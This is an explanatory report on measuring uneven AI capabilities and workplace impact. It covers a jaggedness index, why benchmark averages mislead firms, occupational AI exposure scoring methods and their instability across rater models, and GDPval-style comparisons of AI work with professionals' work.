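The researchers deliberately picked the hard case, so the result shows that such tasks existed but not how common they were. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a 2026 model might well read the notes correctly. The finding about the users has aged better. Many of these skilled people, working on a familiar kind of problem, followed the AI to a wrong answer that they would probably have avoided alone. A task's difficulty for people was a poor guide to whether AI could do it.

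### From a profile to a single number

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure whether one model is more uneven than another, which anecdotes about clocks and proofs can't show. They work at Google DeepMind, and the first author, Meredith Ringel Morris, also led the "Levels of AGI" paper.

The method starts with a list of abilities. The list could consist of mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning; practical skills, such as coding and writing; or the tasks people actually use AI for. A list of faculties is short and stable, but a high score for memory may not translate into useful work. Practical skills are easier for a buyer to interpret, but there can be thousands of them. Data on actual use always lag behind the technology.

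Evaluators next choose a human standard, either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. Morris and colleagues compare models with groups because each person's abilities are uneven too. A model then counts as jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern.

For each task $i$, they compare the model's score $x_i$ with the human average $\mu_i$, and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how much people's scores vary:

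$$z'_i=\max\!\left(-C,\ \min\!\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

A result of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. The limit $C$, with a suggested value of 3, keeps a single ability far above human level (or a task that no human can do) from outweighing everything else. The jaggedness profile is a bar chart of the $z'_i$.

The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of those bars:

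$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $\bar z'$ is the average bar height. $J$ is 0 if every bar has the same height, and it can't exceed $C$. Subtracting the previous model's $J$ from the new model's shows whether a developer's models are becoming smoother.

Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two Gemini models and two tests. AIME is a mathematics contest for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

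| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025, $z'$ | 0 | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% (22.8) | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1, $z'$ | 0 | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average $z'$ | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| $J$ | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the bars. $J$ fell by about 0.6 because the newer model improved far more at puzzles than at mathematics. But the maximum AIME score is 15 points, so Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room left to improve. Even a model that could do excellent mathematical research could have gained at most 0.2 more on that bar. Some of the apparent smoothing may therefore come from the cap on AIME scores.

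Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have a $J$ of about 0.47, because a perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME but only 1.57 on the puzzles. The human standards also differ between the tests. People who sit AIME are unusually good at mathematics. If ordinary adults were the standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics bar would presumably reach the limit of 3, and its $J$ would rise from 1.50 to about 2.0. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration and leave proper estimates for future work.

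Even a well-made index can't show how capable a model is overall, because $J$ is 0 whether the model is equally hopeless at everything or equally superhuman at everything. Morris and colleagues therefore also want to track the "floor", the level that a system reaches across all the abilities. They think that a system with high peaks could transform parts of society well before its floor reaches AGI, but that high peaks would probably achieve little if the floor were very low. For example, great mathematical skill may not be useful without some minimum of memory and planning. This hypothesis is plausible, and if it is right, whether strong AI is already here for some tasks depends partly on how bad the system is at the rest.

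They expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses. New models don't improve in every respect at once. On Artificial Analysis's test of long office assignments, Astra did better than its predecessor on the graders' listed requirements and on quality of analysis, but worse on presentation.

### Where the unevenness comes from

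One proposed cause is how developers train models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. A program can easily check a sum, or software that has tests to pass, but it can't check whether a literature course is fun. According to Stanford HAI, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, learned to reason in roughly this way, by comparing groups of its own outputs against fixed rules.

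The results fit this explanation. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) describes AI as racing ahead in mathematics and programming while struggling elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, AI performance rose from about 60% of the human level in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. But this is only a correlation. Programming also has vast amounts of public text to learn from and customers willing to pay, and either could have led to the same strong results.

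Clock reading doesn't fit this explanation well. A computer can draw any number of clocks set to known times and label the answers automatically, and Güzelant and colleagues took their training images from a public collection of a million. Clock reading was therefore about as easy to check as algebra, yet models were terrible at it. Checkable answers make a skill easier to train, but developers still have to choose to train it. A better test of the explanation would measure the same model's jaggedness before and after this stage of training. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers do this, and they mention only as a possibility that such training makes models more uneven.

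The other common explanation is uneven data, and the best evidence for it is the 10:10 habit. Cazzaniga asked 52 image models for clocks without specifying a time, and in 67% of the pictures all three clocks showed 10:10. Cazzaniga presumes that the models picked this up from advertising photographs. The study wasn't designed to find the habit's origin, but it's hard to see where else such a specific mistake could come from.

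Lopsided training photographs do not seem to be the whole problem. Güzelant and colleagues further trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older image generator, on 10,406 pictures of clocks in which 10:10 was less common than the average time. When the request gave the time in ordinary text, the retrained model still got both hands right in under 1% of pictures. When the researchers instead supplied the angles of the hands as numbers, in a form that treats 359° and 1° as neighbors, it got both right in 63–78%, depending on which AI read the clocks.

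So lopsided data may explain why the wrong answer is so often 10:10, but this model also had trouble turning a time like "7:15" into the angles of the two hands. The experiment gave an old model only a small amount of extra training, so more data, or better use of it, might have been enough. GPT 2.5's success shows that a newer generator can draw the right time from text alone.

Reading clocks may involve a separate weakness in vision. According to *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touches the labels on the scale, but accuracy collapses when the tip stops short, as an hour hand's usually does, and they have to work out where the line would meet the scale. This resembles an old observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Morris and colleagues recall, that reasoning takes a computer relatively little work and perception a great deal.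 People tend to think perception is easier than reasoning because seeing takes them no effort, which is one reason AI's failures look so strange.

### Why an average score misleads

A lawyer who asks AI about a lease needs to know how reliable it is on that lease, but usually knows only how well it does on average. The economist Joshua Gans starts from this problem in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), where he compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions the AI can answer correctly, and the planks between them are answers it has to interpolate. Planks sag more over a longer span, and in the same way the AI's answers are less reliable where the pylons are farther apart.

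Suppose half the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8. The average span is 5 meters. But in every 10 meters of walking, a person spends 2 on a short span and 8 on a long one, so the average that the walker experiences is

$$0.2\times 2+0.8\times 8=6.8\ \text{meters}.$$

Someone who can tolerate an average span of 6 meters would cross the bridge based on the first figure but should refuse to cross based on the second. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 meters and the experienced average to 3.4 meters, but the walker still spends 80% of the journey on the long spans. Similarly, a bigger model may make fewer errors without spreading them more evenly.

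In the formal version, the expected squared error at a point $x$ between pylons at $a$ and $b$ is

$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a},$$

which is zero at the pylons and largest halfway between them. If the pylons stand at random, the gap around a randomly chosen question is on average twice as long as the average gap. The factor of two depends on that assumption, and pylons are a metaphor that Gans has not measured in any real model. Besides, a test would make the walker's mistake only if it counted each span once. A test that sampled questions in the way users come across them would get the right average.

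Real tests don't sample that way, however, because every organization has its own mix of work. A revised version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), makes this the central point. A firm will do worse than the benchmark suggests exactly when the tasks it uses most are those that the AI handles worst. If $w_i$ is task $i$'s share of the firm's work, $b_i$ its share of the benchmark and $e_i$ the AI's error rate, then

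$$\text{firm's error}-\text{benchmark error}=\sum_i (w_i-b_i)\,e_i.$$

Take two law firms and four tasks (the figures are invented):

| Task | AI's error rate | Share of benchmark | Share at firm A | Share at firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing documents | 2% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Drafting letters | 5% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Drafting leases | 10% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Reading scanned site plans | 40% | 25% | 10% | 60% |
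| **Average error** | | **14.25%** | **7.8%** | **26.7%** |

For firm B, the four terms of the sum are −0.3, −0.75, −0.5 and +14 percentage points, which add up to +12.45. Almost all of the difference comes from site plans. With the same AI, firm A's error rate is 6.45 points below the benchmark figure.

The benchmark can also lead a firm to buy the wrong product. A rival system that makes errors 12% of the time on every task would beat the jagged system on the benchmark, where the jagged system's error rate is 14.25%. Firm B should buy the rival, but firm A should not, because the jagged system gets only 7.8% of firm A's work wrong. Indexes that combine many tests have a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes one, warns that highly specialized models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

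It is also unclear what a developer should fix, because the benefit of a repair depends on the firm. Halving the error rate on site plans would cut firm B's overall error rate by 12 points and firm A's by 2. Halving the other three error rates together would cut firm B's by only 1.35 points. Gans concludes that firms should use knowledge of their own workflow to direct spending on reliability toward specific repairs, whose value a public benchmark does not show.

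The sum treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are: a misread boundary can lose a case, while a typing error in a letter is a nuisance. *The Benchmark Trap* describes the same problem in weather forecasting, where a model can improve on an evenly weighted average while getting worse at every location that matters to wind farm owners, for example. A firm can fix the formula by replacing each error rate with the expected cost of errors on that task.

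The shares aren't fixed either, because people respond to the errors they see. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, reports an experiment with 577 participants in which people who had seen an AI make more errors used it less. If firm B's lawyers stopped using AI altogether after a few bad site plans, they would lose its help with everything else. If they stopped using it only for site plans, AI would still handle 40% of the firm's work, with an error rate of 6.75%. To do that, they need to know which task AI does badly, so Gans wants AI providers to publish results for each category of task and let firms apply their own weights.

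## How do economists score which work tasks AI could speed up?

Researchers were estimating how much work computers could take over before today's AI models existed. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, scored whole occupations and put about 47% of US employment at risk of automation. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026), Frey and Osborne went through O\*NET's descriptions of 70 jobs and marked each job as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O\*NET ratings of things that computers did badly, such as persuasion, originality and finger dexterity. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of full automation.

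The economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn repeated the exercise using tasks and allowed for differences between people in the same occupation. Gupta and Kumar report that the share at high risk then fell to 9–14% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The later estimate was lower at least partly because it looked at people's tasks instead of whole occupations. Suppose 100 people work as bookkeepers, and the standard description of a bookkeeper looks automatable. A score for the occupation puts all 100 at risk. If 80 of them also spend much of the week advising clients, which is harder to automate, a score based on their tasks puts only 20 at risk. This difference in method may not explain the whole drop, because the two estimates cover different countries. Most economists have since scored something smaller than an occupation.

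To score human abilities, Felten, Raj and Seamans chose ten fast-improving uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and asked 2,000 people online whether each use could serve for each of O\*NET's 52 abilities. An occupation's score depends on which abilities it needs and how much. The scores are relative, with the average occupation at zero, so we can use them to rank a lawyer above a roofer but not to measure how much of a lawyer's work AI could speed up.

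### A rubric for single tasks

The most widely used scores come from a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. *GPTs are GPTs* scores each O\*NET task by whether access to a language model would at least halve the time it takes, at equal quality. "Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that the worker had help.

The rater imagines a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model can take in about 2,000 words at a time and knows nothing about the past year unless the worker supplies it. Each task then gets one of four labels:

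| Label | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model can't halve the time at equal quality, or the task needs a lot of human interaction | Repairing equipment after an inspection |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone can halve the time | Translating a text; summarizing a medium-length document |
| E2, exposure with added software | The model alone may not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would | Searching a firm's own records; negotiating a contract |
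| E3, exposure with images | The model and a system that views, captions and creates images would save significant time | Reading text from a PDF; editing a picture |

Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It also discards information about how much time AI saves. A task that AI shortens by 45% isn't counted, while one that AI finishes in seconds counts the same as one that takes half as long.

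For their analysis they merged E3 into E2 and calculated three scores for each occupation. If $e_1$ is the share of its tasks with the label E1, and $e_2$ the share with E2 or E3, then

$$\alpha=e_1,\qquad \beta=e_1+\tfrac12 e_2,\qquad \zeta=e_1+e_2.$$

The half in $\beta$, their preferred score, allows for the extra investment that the software would need.

Take an invented occupation, the leasing officer, with ten tasks:

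| Task | Label |
|---|---|
| Write letters to tenants | E1 |
| Summarize complaints | E1 |
| Translate notices | E1 |
| Search the firm's files for earlier leases | E2 |
| Report on current local rents | E2 |
| Review leases longer than 2,000 words | E2 |
| Copy the terms of scanned leases into a table | E3 |
| Show premises to possible tenants | E0 |
| Inspect buildings for damage | E0 |
| Meet repair crews on site | E0 |

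Three tasks are E1 and four are E2 or E3, so $\alpha$ is 30%, $\beta$ is $30+\tfrac12\times 40=50\%$, and $\zeta$ is 70%. The 70% is the share of tasks AI could speed up, not the share of the job it can do. If every task takes equally long and AI exactly halves the time for those seven, the officer saves 35% of the week, but only once somebody has built the software.

### The 2023 results

Using $\beta$, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations where at least 10% of tasks were exposed, and 19% were in occupations where more than half were. About 15% of all tasks were E1. The share that was either E1 or E2 was 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's.

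According to the human labels, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the language model alone. The share rose to 49% with full credit for added software, which didn't yet exist.

Better-paid occupations tended to score higher, which reversed the pattern of earlier automation. Interpreters, survey researchers and writers were near the top of the human ratings. In 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and athletes, no task was exposed.

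The human raters were the researchers themselves, who labeled the clearly physical activities, and contractors who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models. They knew the technology better than the jobs. They mostly labeled broad "work activities" without seeing which occupation each belonged to. One such activity, carrying out sales or other financial transactions, is done both by casino cashiers, who handle cash in person, and by online merchants, who need only a computer.

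An early version of GPT-4 labeled every task separately. It agreed with the human raters about E1 on 80.8% of tasks, which sounds good. But people gave the E1 label to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%, so two raters who handed out labels at random at those rates would have agreed on

$$0.15\times0.14+0.85\times0.86\approx 75\%$$

of them. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels was only 0.22. On whether a task was exposed at all, with or without added software, they agreed 82.1% of the time, against about 50% by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. The raters could therefore tell exposed tasks from unexposed ones fairly well, but they could hardly agree on which ones a chatbot could speed up by itself. Even this may flatter GPT-4, because the researchers had adjusted its instructions to bring its answers closer to human labels.

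### The choice of rater

Since then, researchers have often left the labeling to AI alone. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested how much the scores depend on which model does the labeling. They gave three newer models the same rubric and tasks and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, with agreement as low as 57%. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Northwestern University's account of the study, reports that the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower.

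In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), eight AI models agreed only moderately on how exposed tasks were to AI, but they tended to agree on which tasks were more exposed than others. Scores also varied with the age of the model. Those from older and newer versions of the same model correlated at 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Nova, compared with 0.68 for two current models from different companies. Averaging the scores of several models, as the study does, reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but it can't remove a mistake that all of them make.

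The 2023 scores are also based on what a chatbot could do in 2023. Reviewing a lease longer than 2,000 words was an E2 task then, but any current chatbot can read a long lease without extra software. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the limitations of the old model, the American list of occupations and the division of work into separate tasks compound one another, and that people who reuse the scores often omit the warnings. Three MIT researchers, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, argue in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) that exposure scores are measurements from a particular date and need to be repeated regularly.

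### Raters with evidence in front of them

In November 2026, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi published a new index in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, for which seven openly available AI models labeled all 18,796 O\*NET tasks. The rubric now assumes an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts, but has no other access to company systems.

For each task, the models receive up to five passages from a collection of about 32,000 news articles and 21,000 research abstracts, along with six facts about the occupation's working conditions, such as how often workers talk face to face. The models must split the task into two to five parts and label the whole task according to the part that takes the most time. If a nurse spends an hour treating a patient and five minutes writing it up, the task doesn't count as exposed just because AI could speed up the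 notes.

Six of the seven models gave the E1 label to more tasks than GPT-4 had in 2023. The big difference was in E2 and E3, which GPT-4 had given to 41.4% of tasks and the new raters gave to only 12–24%. The total therefore depends on how much credit an index gives to software that nobody has built. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations with a score above 0.5:

| Credit for E2 and E3 | GPT-4's 2023 labels | New index | New index, calibrated on use |
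|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Mouchel and colleagues conclude that data can't determine how much credit is right. A government that wants to know who needs help this year might reasonably give none, while a university planning ten years ahead might give full credit. Anyone who publishes a single total has to choose one amount of credit for all readers.

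"Calibrated" means that the researchers weighted the seven raters so that their combined scores came as close as possible to recorded use of Claude in the Anthropic Economic Index. This method has two problems. About 92% of the tasks in the comparison showed no recorded use, so the procedure favored whichever model gave the lowest scores, and one cautious model, Qwen3, received 51% of the weight. The measure of use also counts only tasks that GPT-4 had rated as exposed in 2023, so it isn't independent of the old scores. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do, which seems right.

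The evidence and instructions made a larger difference than the calibration. Without them, the same models at half credit put 69.0 million workers above the line instead of 39.0 million. The researchers removed the passages, the working conditions and the rule about the longest part together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them lowered the scores. The additions also didn't make the models better at ranking tasks by whether people use Claude for them.

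Some occupations' scores changed a lot between the 2023 scores and the calibrated index. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, which is odd for a job that is largely transcription. This is probably because the rubric treats in-person work as unexposed and assumes the AI has no sensors. The raters are also fairly small models assessing what larger ones can do, so their scores may be too low.

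### Weighting tasks by how often people do them

The leasing officer's scores counted translating notices as much as showing premises, even if the officer translates four notices a year and shows premises three times a day. Eloundou and colleagues usually gave O\*NET's "core" tasks twice the weight of its "supplemental" ones. They also tried weighting tasks by importance, which didn't change their findings significantly. But they concede that ignoring importance gives some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

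Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, propose using frequency instead. O\*NET's surveys ask workers whether they do a task and, if so, how often, on a seven-step scale that ends at "hourly or more". Bouquet and Sheffi convert the answers into yearly counts: 0 for never, then 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080. If $p_{k,r}$ is the share of workers who give answer $r$ for task $k$, and $w_r$ is the count for that answer, then the average number of times a year $\mu_k$ and the task's share of the job $\pi_k$ are

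$$\mu_k=\sum_r w_r\,p_{k,r},\qquad \pi_k=\frac{\mu_k}{\sum_j\mu_j}.$$

For example, if 40% of workers never do a task and 60% do it daily (260 times a year), $\mu_k$ is 156. The occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by $\pi_k$.

Suppose the leasing officer does the E1 tasks 368 times a year in total, the E2 and E3 tasks 156 times, and the E0 tasks 1,144 times. For the middle row of the table, suppose also that the three E0 tasks and the review of long leases are core.

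| Weighting | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\zeta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equal | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Core tasks count double | 21% | 39% | 57% |
| By frequency | 22% | 27% | 31% |

The job looks half exposed by one method and about a quarter exposed by another, although nobody has changed a label.

However, the method assumes that every occurrence of every task in a job takes equally long, so it gives too little weight to rare but lengthy tasks. If the officer reviews 24 long leases a year and each takes ten times as long as any other task, $\zeta$ rises from 31% to 39%. Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by letting nonroutine tasks take twice as long as routine ones, and the original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new shares. When nonroutine tasks took five times as long, that figure fell to 56%. O\*NET also has frequency data for only about 12,500 tasks, so the method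 leaves out roughly a third of the list.

Bouquet and Sheffi found that an occupation's three largest tasks make up 31% of its work on average. When they applied the weights to GPT-4's labels from 2023, E1 tasks came to 15% of all labor and E2 tasks to 42%. The total of 57% is close to the 56% they would get by counting every task equally. So weighting by frequency can change a single job's score without changing the national total much. Weighting by pay raises the total to about 66%, with E2 tasks accounting for about 51% of wages and E1 tasks for another 15%.

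### Comparing countries

O\*NET describes American work, and two studies from 2026 extend exposure scores to other countries in different ways. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, keep each occupation's score fixed and vary the mix of jobs. A country's exposure is

$$n_i=\frac{\sum_j c_{ij}\,e_j}{\sum_j c_{ij}},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of people in country $i$ who work in occupation $j$, and $e_j$ is that occupation's exposure according to the International Labour Organization. Among 141 countries, Luxembourg, with its many finance workers, scores highest at 0.37, and Burundi lowest at 0.14. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with separate figures, mainly because more of them work in offices and sales.

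Burundi's score of 0.14 is less informative than it looks. About 0.10 of it, or 69%, comes from subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers, whose work few people would describe as exposed to AI. Each has a small score, but there are so many of them that the scores add up.

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to classify the same 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. A task counted as exposed if available technology could feasibly take over a meaningful part of its labor in that country. The share of tasks classified as exposed ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43.2% of tasks are exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries.

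These percentages cover all automation, including industrial robots and simple rule-based software. AI matters for roughly 35% of the exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest, so China's 61.6% is not a measure of its exposure to AI alone.

The top country scores about 19 times as high as the bottom one in the *Atlas*, and 2.6 times as high in the study by Murugan and colleagues. The two studies cover different technologies. Murugan and colleagues also assume that a programmer in New Delhi is as exposed as one in San Francisco, while the *Atlas* figures count every task equally, even if hardly anyone in the country does it.

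One worry about the *Atlas* is that its language model may simply give poor countries lower scores because they are poor. Garg and colleagues tested the scores on countries they had left out when fitting their predictions. The country-specific scores predicted how advanced firms' technology was better than fixed industry scores did in 11 of 12 countries. Adding the scores for AI improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 countries. These results suggest that the scores contain some information about local conditions. For single tasks, though, the association with Claude use was only about 0.02, so there is little reason to trust individual scores.

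### What the scores predict

Exposure scores are good at separating desk work from physical work, and much of their apparent success comes from that. Mouchel and colleagues found that when one task that people use Claude for is paired with one that they don't, the 2023 scores rank the first higher 77% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Among tasks that the scores already rated as exposed, the figure fell to 54%. The new index reached 64% on these tasks, and the versions without added evidence did slightly better, so they give some information about which exposed tasks people use Claude for, but not a lot.

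*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) found the same pattern with a different score, which rates whether AI could learn a task by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training described earlier. Across all occupations, the new scores correlated with $\beta$ at 0.91–0.92. Without the tasks physically out of AI's reach, the correlation dropped to 0.38–0.43, so the two measures can both give roofers low scores and still differ on accountants and lawyers.

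A country's exposure score predicts how many of its people use AI, but its share of white-collar workers predicts this just as well. According to Murugan and colleagues, that share explains 91% of the variation in exposure between countries. When they predicted AI use from that share and the country's income, adding exposure barely improved their predictions.

The scores are even less informative about whether workers gain or lose. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately didn't distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. If leasing officers write letters twice as fast, their employer might dismiss some of them or rent out more buildings, and $\beta$ is the same in both cases. Economists can later compare employment in high-scoring and low-scoring places, but the result can again depend on the choice of rater. When Yin and colleagues compared US counties this way, they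 found a statistically significant negative effect using one AI model's labels and a positive effect too small to distinguish from zero using another's.

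## How does AI's work compare with professionals' on single, well-specified assignments?

Exposure scores record what raters think AI could do with a task. Testing whether it can means turning the task into a specific assignment, giving it to a model and having someone who knows the job grade the result. For example, O\*NET's entry for drafting legal documents would have to become an assignment such as drafting a lease for a shop, with a given rent, a start date and a landlord who won't pay for repairs.

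### How GDPval turns jobs into assignments

OpenAI published the best-known test of this kind, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025. *GDPval* covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it considers occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital and includes up to five with the largest total wages. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and concierges, and their workers earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

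Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 assignments based on their own work. Each assignment has a request, often with files attached, and a deliverable, the finished product that the professional made. Other experts reviewed each assignment about five times, partly to check that a colleague could complete it from the information supplied. The average assignment takes a professional seven hours.

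The team's 2026 poster on *GDPval* includes one of the requests. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a PDF guide showing colleagues how to enter bookings for new members who need somewhere to stay while they buy or build a house. One attached file lists the steps and another contains the screenshots, so the concierge has to make the guide clear and professional but doesn't have to find out how the booking system works.

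Experts in the same occupation compared AI's deliverable with the professional's, without labels, and judged whether AI's was better, as good or worse. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model made three attempts at each of the 220 assignments that OpenAI has made public, and three experts graded each attempt. The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

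### From 48% to 74%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the first results. Experts judged its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. That is slightly further from parity than many people thought, because the figure includes ties. If two equally good professionals tied 10% of the time, each would win 45% of comparisons and so do at least as well as the other in 55%.

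AI has since passed that mark. On the 2026 poster the top model reaches about 74%, and several others are above 50%.

OpenAI now also uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the November 2026 model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This gain shows that the models are improving, but not how close they are to professionals, and outsiders can't rerun the test. Artificial Analysis has a separate test with a similar name, GDPval-AA v2, which uses the public assignments to compare models mainly with one another, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

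The first results varied a lot between occupations. The strongest models came close to professionals in government, retail and wholesale work, while in some occupations every model did badly. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that experts usually preferred the work of both Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 to that of human software developers. Models did best on assignments that take a professional less than two hours.

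Language models did worst on assignments that called for plain text. Claude's win rate was 14% for plain text and 48% for PowerPoint files, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). But different occupations produce different kinds of files, so the format itself may not be the reason.

When other experts reviewed the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost to professionals, they rated about half as usable but weaker than the professional's and about 29% as bad or catastrophic. In the remaining 23% of cases, they thought GPT-5's version was better. Catastrophic work, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, made up about 3% of the losses, or just under 2% of everything GPT-5 produced if it lost around 60% of the time. That rate would be tolerable for drafts that somebody checks, but unacceptable for a clinic that sends them straight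 to patients.

### How much time does this save?

GPT-5 completed the assignments about 90 times as fast as the professionals. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) puts the figure at roughly 100 times for the leading models, and notes that this excludes the time people spend overseeing and correcting the work.

An appendix to *GDPval* puts some of that time back in. Suppose a professional asks the model for a deliverable once, checks it, and does the whole job by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

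$$T=M+R+(1-w)H,$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the time it takes to check the work, $w$ is the chance that the work is good enough, and $H$ is the time the professional would need alone. On the public assignments $H$ averaged 404 minutes and $R$ 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a $w$ of 39%, so

$$T=4.5+109+0.61\times404\approx 360\ \text{minutes}.$$

The professional finishes 1.12 times as fast rather than 90 times as fast. With GPT-4o, whose $w$ was 12.5%, the same procedure takes about 464 minutes, so the professional would finish sooner without the model. AI saves time only when $w$ exceeds $(M+R)/H$, which is about 28% here. If $w$ were 74% and the other figures stayed the same, $T$ would be about 219 minutes, a little over half the original time.

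The formula underestimates AI in some ways, because a professional would often fix a weak draft instead of starting again, and would accept some drafts that are slightly worse than their own. It also overestimates AI in another way, because it leaves out the harm from any catastrophic mistake missed in the check.

### Workers grade 6,648 tasks

GDPval covers 44 occupations in depth. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the MIT FutureTech research group, covers far more of the economy with much smaller assignments. The researchers used GPT-4 to select the O\*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, 63% of the list. GPT-5 then turned each task into scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. The published results cover 6,648 of the tasks and 41 models, the newest from August 2025.

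The researchers recruited graders online, all of them Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation. The graders first confirmed that a scenario was realistic and representative, then scored five answers to it without knowing that AI had written them. They used a scale from 1 to 9, based on what a manager would think of the answer. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks or implausible time estimates.

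Over all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The share of usable answers differed between groups of occupations, but less than you might expect:

| Group of occupations | Answers usable without edits |
|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% |
| Management | 56.0% |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% |
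| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% |

The 69% figure for mechanics covers only paperwork and similar tasks, because the researchers removed the purely physical ones. It therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 69% of a mechanic's job. The remaining tasks may be simpler than a lawyer's.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. The fitted curve for the chance $p$ of a usable answer is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=1.02-0.27\log_{10}T,$$

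where $T$ is the number of minutes a person would need. It gives 68% for a task of 10 minutes, 62% for 100 minutes and 55% for 1,000 minutes, which is about two working days. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide", because better models improve on short and long tasks alike. They contrast it with a "crashing wave", in which AI goes quickly from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at them. Earlier tests on research and software tasks found a curve four times as steep, perhaps because one bug can break a program while one weak paragraph rarely ruins a plan.

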